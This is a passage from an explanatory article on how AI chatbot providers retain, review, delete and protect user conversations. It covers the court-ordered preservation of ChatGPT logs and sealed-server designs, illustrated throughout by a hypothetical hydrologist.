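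| Chats flagged as breaking the rules | – | – | Up to 2 years | – |
| Safety scores for flagged chats | – | – | Up to 7 years | – |

All these retention periods have exceptions for legal or security reasons. When a service doesn't state how long it keeps a reviewer's copy, users cannot judge the risk of typing something sensitive. Christakis found that DeepSeek's documents were the least clear of the five services' and gave no retention period for reviewed chats.

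If Anthropic's software flags a conversation, Anthropic can keep the text for up to two years and the scores, which are numbers that indicate why the software flagged it, for up to seven. A record that someone triggered a safety warning can therefore remain for five years after the text is deleted. Anthropic uses the scores to check whether a classifier starts to flag more or fewer chats over time.

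Google also keeps some usage data, such as how often someone uses Gemini, until the user deletes the whole Google account. With each chat it stores only a rough location, an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users. A location that rough hides the hydrologist only from someone who knows nothing else about her. Among 1,000 people, a trait shared by one in 200 would leave five candidates on average, and a second trait that rare would usually leave only her.

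### How a setting or a click extends the period

Claude's five-year period applies only to chats that a user starts or resumes after allowing training. If the hydrologist reopened an old conversation about the custody case to correct a date, the longer period would apply unless she later deleted the conversation. Christakis recommends separating the two choices, so that agreeing to training doesn't affect how long the company keeps the text.

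Feedback can affect how long chats are kept more than the settings do. If a Gemini user turns off the "Keep Activity" setting, Google stores her chats for only 72 hours. If she then rates an answer, Google collects the previous 24 hours of her chats as context, including uploaded files and material from connected apps. It can keep reviewed feedback and the associated conversations for up to three years. By clicking thumbs-down on an answer about a river, the hydrologist might also submit the question about her tablets that she asked that morning.

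Anthropic keeps data connected with feedback for five years. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, ratings override an opt-out from training. OpenAI may also train on sessions in its Trusted Access programmes, which support more sensitive work such as cybersecurity, even if the user has switched training off.

Temporary chats avoid most of this as long as they remain temporary. But if a ChatGPT user saves one, it becomes an ordinary chat, and her usual settings for training and memory apply to it.

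### Deleting a chat and deleting a memory

Deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not necessarily delete a memory that the software saved from it, according to OpenAI, because the service stores the two separately. To remove her illness from ChatGPT, the hydrologist would have to:

1. delete the saved memory that mentions it, and remove it from the memory summary;
2. delete every chat in which she mentioned it, including archived chats;
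3. delete any relevant files from her library, since these can remain after she deletes the chat in which she uploaded them;
4. disconnect any app that contains the same information, such as a mailbox with letters from her clinic.

After a user deletes a memory, OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days. If she deletes a memory about an illness but keeps the chats that mention it, the software could record the illness again from those chats. Disconnecting a mailbox prevents future access but does not delete earlier conversations that used its contents.

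According to Google, users can stop Gemini from using a past chat's contents for personalisation by deleting the chat, whereas ChatGPT requires at least two actions for the same result. Instructions that a user has asked Gemini to save are separate and remain until the user deletes them.

### The order to keep deleted chats

A court order can prevent a provider from deleting conversations. News publishers suing OpenAI wanted it to keep conversations that it would normally have erased, in case they contained evidence of copyright infringement. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI did not say that it would. On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered it to preserve, from then on, all output logs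 that it would otherwise delete. The order expressly applied even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

OpenAI (2025) asked the judge the next day to reconsider the order, arguing that it forced the company to disregard its commitments to hundreds of millions of people. She refused on 16 May. At a hearing later that month, she stressed that the order was temporary and that nobody would make the data public (Bloomberg Government, *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case*, 2025).

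District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025), he found it permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. By that reasoning, a user's wish to delete a chat could be a reason to preserve it, although most people who delete chats about an illness or a divorce are surely not hiding copyright infringement.

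According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the preservation order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and companies that used OpenAI's models through its API. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement. The judge had excluded Enterprise customers but could have decided otherwise. Customers with zero retention had stronger protection, because OpenAI had never stored their prompts and so had nothing to preserve.

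OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September, after 136 days, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts connected with about 90 listed internet domains, mostly news websites, wherever the users were.

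In October 2025 OpenAI said it was still storing some data from April to September of that year, which only a small legal and security team could access. The data probably goes back to April because chats deleted in the second half of that month were still in their 30-day waiting period when the order arrived. OpenAI said it would not hand this data to the publishers or the court at that time. The dispute over the 20 million logs was separate. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting ChatGPT logs.

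Deletion therefore protected people whose chats OpenAI had finished erasing before the order. It did not protect many of those who deleted a chat in the following months, even though the chat would have disappeared from their screens as usual. European users were better off in the end, but OpenAI had kept their deleted chats for up to four and a half months before their exception took effect.

### What a deletion request can guarantee

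A user who deletes a chat can count on it disappearing from her account. She can expect the provider to erase its main copy within the stated period, unless a legal or security exception applies. Her right to erasure under Article 17 of the GDPR does not cover data needed to establish or defend a legal claim.

The provider may not find copies that it has separated from the hydrologist's account. OpenAI's promise to delete chats within 30 days does not cover those it has already de-identified and disconnected from her account. Google says reviewed chats survive deletion because they are not linked to the account. But a reviewer's copy that mentions her job and her flood model may still identify her to a reader, even though Google no longer connects it to her. She could try to help the provider find the copy by supplying a distinctive sentence from the conversation, as Article 11 allows.

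Deletion also cannot undo training. Anthropic stops using a deleted chat for future models, but the chat remains part of finished models and of training runs that have already started. Language models sometimes reproduce text from their training data. Christakis describes an experiment in which researchers at Stanford and Yale had Gemini 2.5 continue passages from the first Harry Potter novel and recovered 76.8% of the book.

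A private chat is much harder to extract than a famous novel. The researchers started from sentences they already knew, but a stranger would not know how the hydrologist's message began. Her message also probably appeared only once in the training data, while a famous novel appears many times. Christakis found few documented cases of a mainstream assistant revealing an identifiable person's private chat. The risk is probably small for most users, but they cannot remove it by deleting the conversation.

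Other companies may still have copies of a deleted conversation. Article 19 requires a controller to tell recipients about an erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. That may help when the recipient is a contractor, but it does little when a search engine has archived a shared link or an advertising company has recorded the conversation's title.

### Limiting who can read the text

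Until the provider deletes a conversation, its safety depends on who can open it. Christakis cites an analysis by the security company NordVPN that found at least six groups or systems with possible access to ChatGPT conversations: employees, contractors, automated classifiers, business administrators, the cloud company that supplies the servers, and police with a valid legal order. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that OpenAI had misled them about outside reviewers. The court has not yet examined that allegation.

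Proper security can support a claim that the data is anonymous for outsiders, but the EDPB's draft does not treat it as enough by itself (paragraphs 89 and 90). The draft is also cautious about who might gain access. In its example, an institute with a patient table has excellent security and stops its staff from copying the table. The institute still assumes that the table could reach hackers, public authorities, courts, people who receive it by mistake, and anyone to whom these people pass it on.

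The table can still be anonymous, because none of these people would know who is in it. Conversations seldom have this protection. A hacker who read the hydrologist's message about the hearing would learn her job and employer, which are often enough to identify her. Restricting access reduces the number of people who might read the message, but those who do read it learn just as much.

Encryption makes text unreadable to anyone without the key. Paragraph 91 treats it as a form of access control, not as anonymisation, because it is designed to be reversible. A company must also consider whether others could break the encryption without the key. If a thief copied the hydrologist's encrypted chats and had no realistic way to decrypt them, the chats could be anonymous for the thief but would remain personal data for a provider that has the key.

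### Keeping the text from the provider

Some systems are designed so that the provider never has readable text, or has it only briefly.

The simplest option is to run the model on the user's own device. Christakis notes that this prevents the provider from using chats for training, human review or advertising, and lets the user control storage. But these models are usually smaller and less capable, and many people lack the hardware or skill to run them. Anyone who can unlock the hydrologist's laptop can still read her chats, which in a household may be a greater risk than the provider's employees reading them.

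End-to-end encrypted storage keeps old conversations on the provider's servers but leaves the key on the user's devices. The provider can see that the hydrologist has an account, when she uses it and roughly how much she stores, but it can't read the history. A large model on a server still has to process each new question as readable text, so encrypted storage protects old text better than new text. Lumo, an assistant the Swiss company Proton launched in 2025, works this way.

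Sealed servers are meant to protect the text during that remaining step. In outline, they work as follows:

1. The user's device asks the server to prove which software it is running. A chip in the server signs the proof.
2. The device compares the proof with a public list of approved software and stops if they do not match.
3. The device encrypts the question so that only the checked server can decrypt it, and sends it through another company's relay, which hides the user's IP address.
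4. The server answers the question and then discards it.

Apple announced its version, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024, and Meta and Google announced theirs in 2025. The table describes the systems as the companies presented them at launch.

| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Google's Private AI Compute | Meta's Private Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used for | Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for the device | Some features of Pixel phones | AI features in WhatsApp, such as message summaries |
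| Who could still read the text | Someone who defeated the hardware or found a flaw in approved software | The same, or Google if the whole organisation decided to | The same as for Apple |
| What the company can log | Technical records of approved types | Anonymised totals | Approved lines, such as error messages |
| Outside review | Apple publishes the software for inspection and offers up to $1 million for serious flaws | NCC Group found a timing weakness that could sometimes reveal who sent a request, and three flaws in the software check | Trail of Bits found 28 problems before launch, eight of them serious |

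The reviews found weaknesses in systems built by some of the world's best-resourced security teams, which is a reason to value outside inspection and to doubt any design that no outsider has examined. Apple's reward offer is weaker evidence than a published audit because it shows that researchers are allowed to look for flaws, but not how thoroughly anyone has looked.

Someone with physical access to a server may also be able to get around its protections. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD server processors. The attack requires access to the inside of the machine, so most hackers could not carry it out, but the company that owns the building could.

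At launch, these systems also covered only particular features, not ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or the Gemini app. They don't change the text, so if the hydrologist's question names her employer, it still identifies her during the few seconds the server holds it, even if nobody can read it.

### A breach, a court order and a change of policy

The protections differ most when something goes wrong.

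| Protection | After a breach | After a court order | After a change of policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed deletion | The provider's main copy is gone | The main copy is gone | The provider cannot reuse the main copy |
| Short retention | The thief gets only recent chats | The court can stop future deletions | The company can keep new chats for longer |
| Limits on staff access | They fail if the thief takes over an authorised account | The company must hand over what it can read | The company can admit more readers |
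| Processing on the device | The thief has to attack each device | The court can turn to the user | An update could start sending chats to the company |
| Storage encrypted with the user's key | The thief gets unreadable text and some account data | The company has only unreadable text, but the court can turn to the user | An update could send the key to the company |
| Sealed servers | There is no stored text to steal | There are no past chats to hand over | Outsiders can see that the software has changed |

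Short retention is most useful against a breach. If the hydrologist had 300 conversations spread evenly over two years and the provider never deleted anything, a thief who copied the database would get all 300. The thief would get about 12 if the provider erased each chat after 30 days, and about one if it erased each after 72 hours. The thief would hardly need the matching methods from the forum experiments to identify her, because the database contains her name.

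Courts can often obtain conversations without going through the provider. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) reports that a Washington Post review found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years. In one, a teenager sued several social media companies, and their lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. Encryption on a server would not necessarily have helped him, since a court can order a party to produce his own records. Orders to providers are rising too. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier, though still a tiny fraction of its hundreds of millions of users.

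Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) argued that OpenAI could have avoided much of its privacy dispute by collecting less data and keeping it for a shorter time. The preservation order gives their argument some support, because it could not affect customers whose prompts OpenAI had never stored. But the article also notes that stored conversations are useful to the people who wrote them. The hydrologist would get much less help with the flood model if the assistant forgot it every evening.

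Companies can change their policies faster than courts decide cases. Until September 2025, Anthropic did not train on consumer chats unless users submitted feedback. It then gave existing users until 28 September to accept new terms, with training switched on unless they turned it off. The company disclosed the change and offered a choice, but people who had picked Claude for its earlier policy had no technical protection against the change.

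Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive subjects such as health. It would combine short retention with encryption, a ban on training and advertising, very limited human review, and separate personalisation. Users could keep their stored history for everything else. However, they would have to recognise a sensitive conversation before it began, and a hydrologist asking about a flood model might start discussing her illness halfway through.
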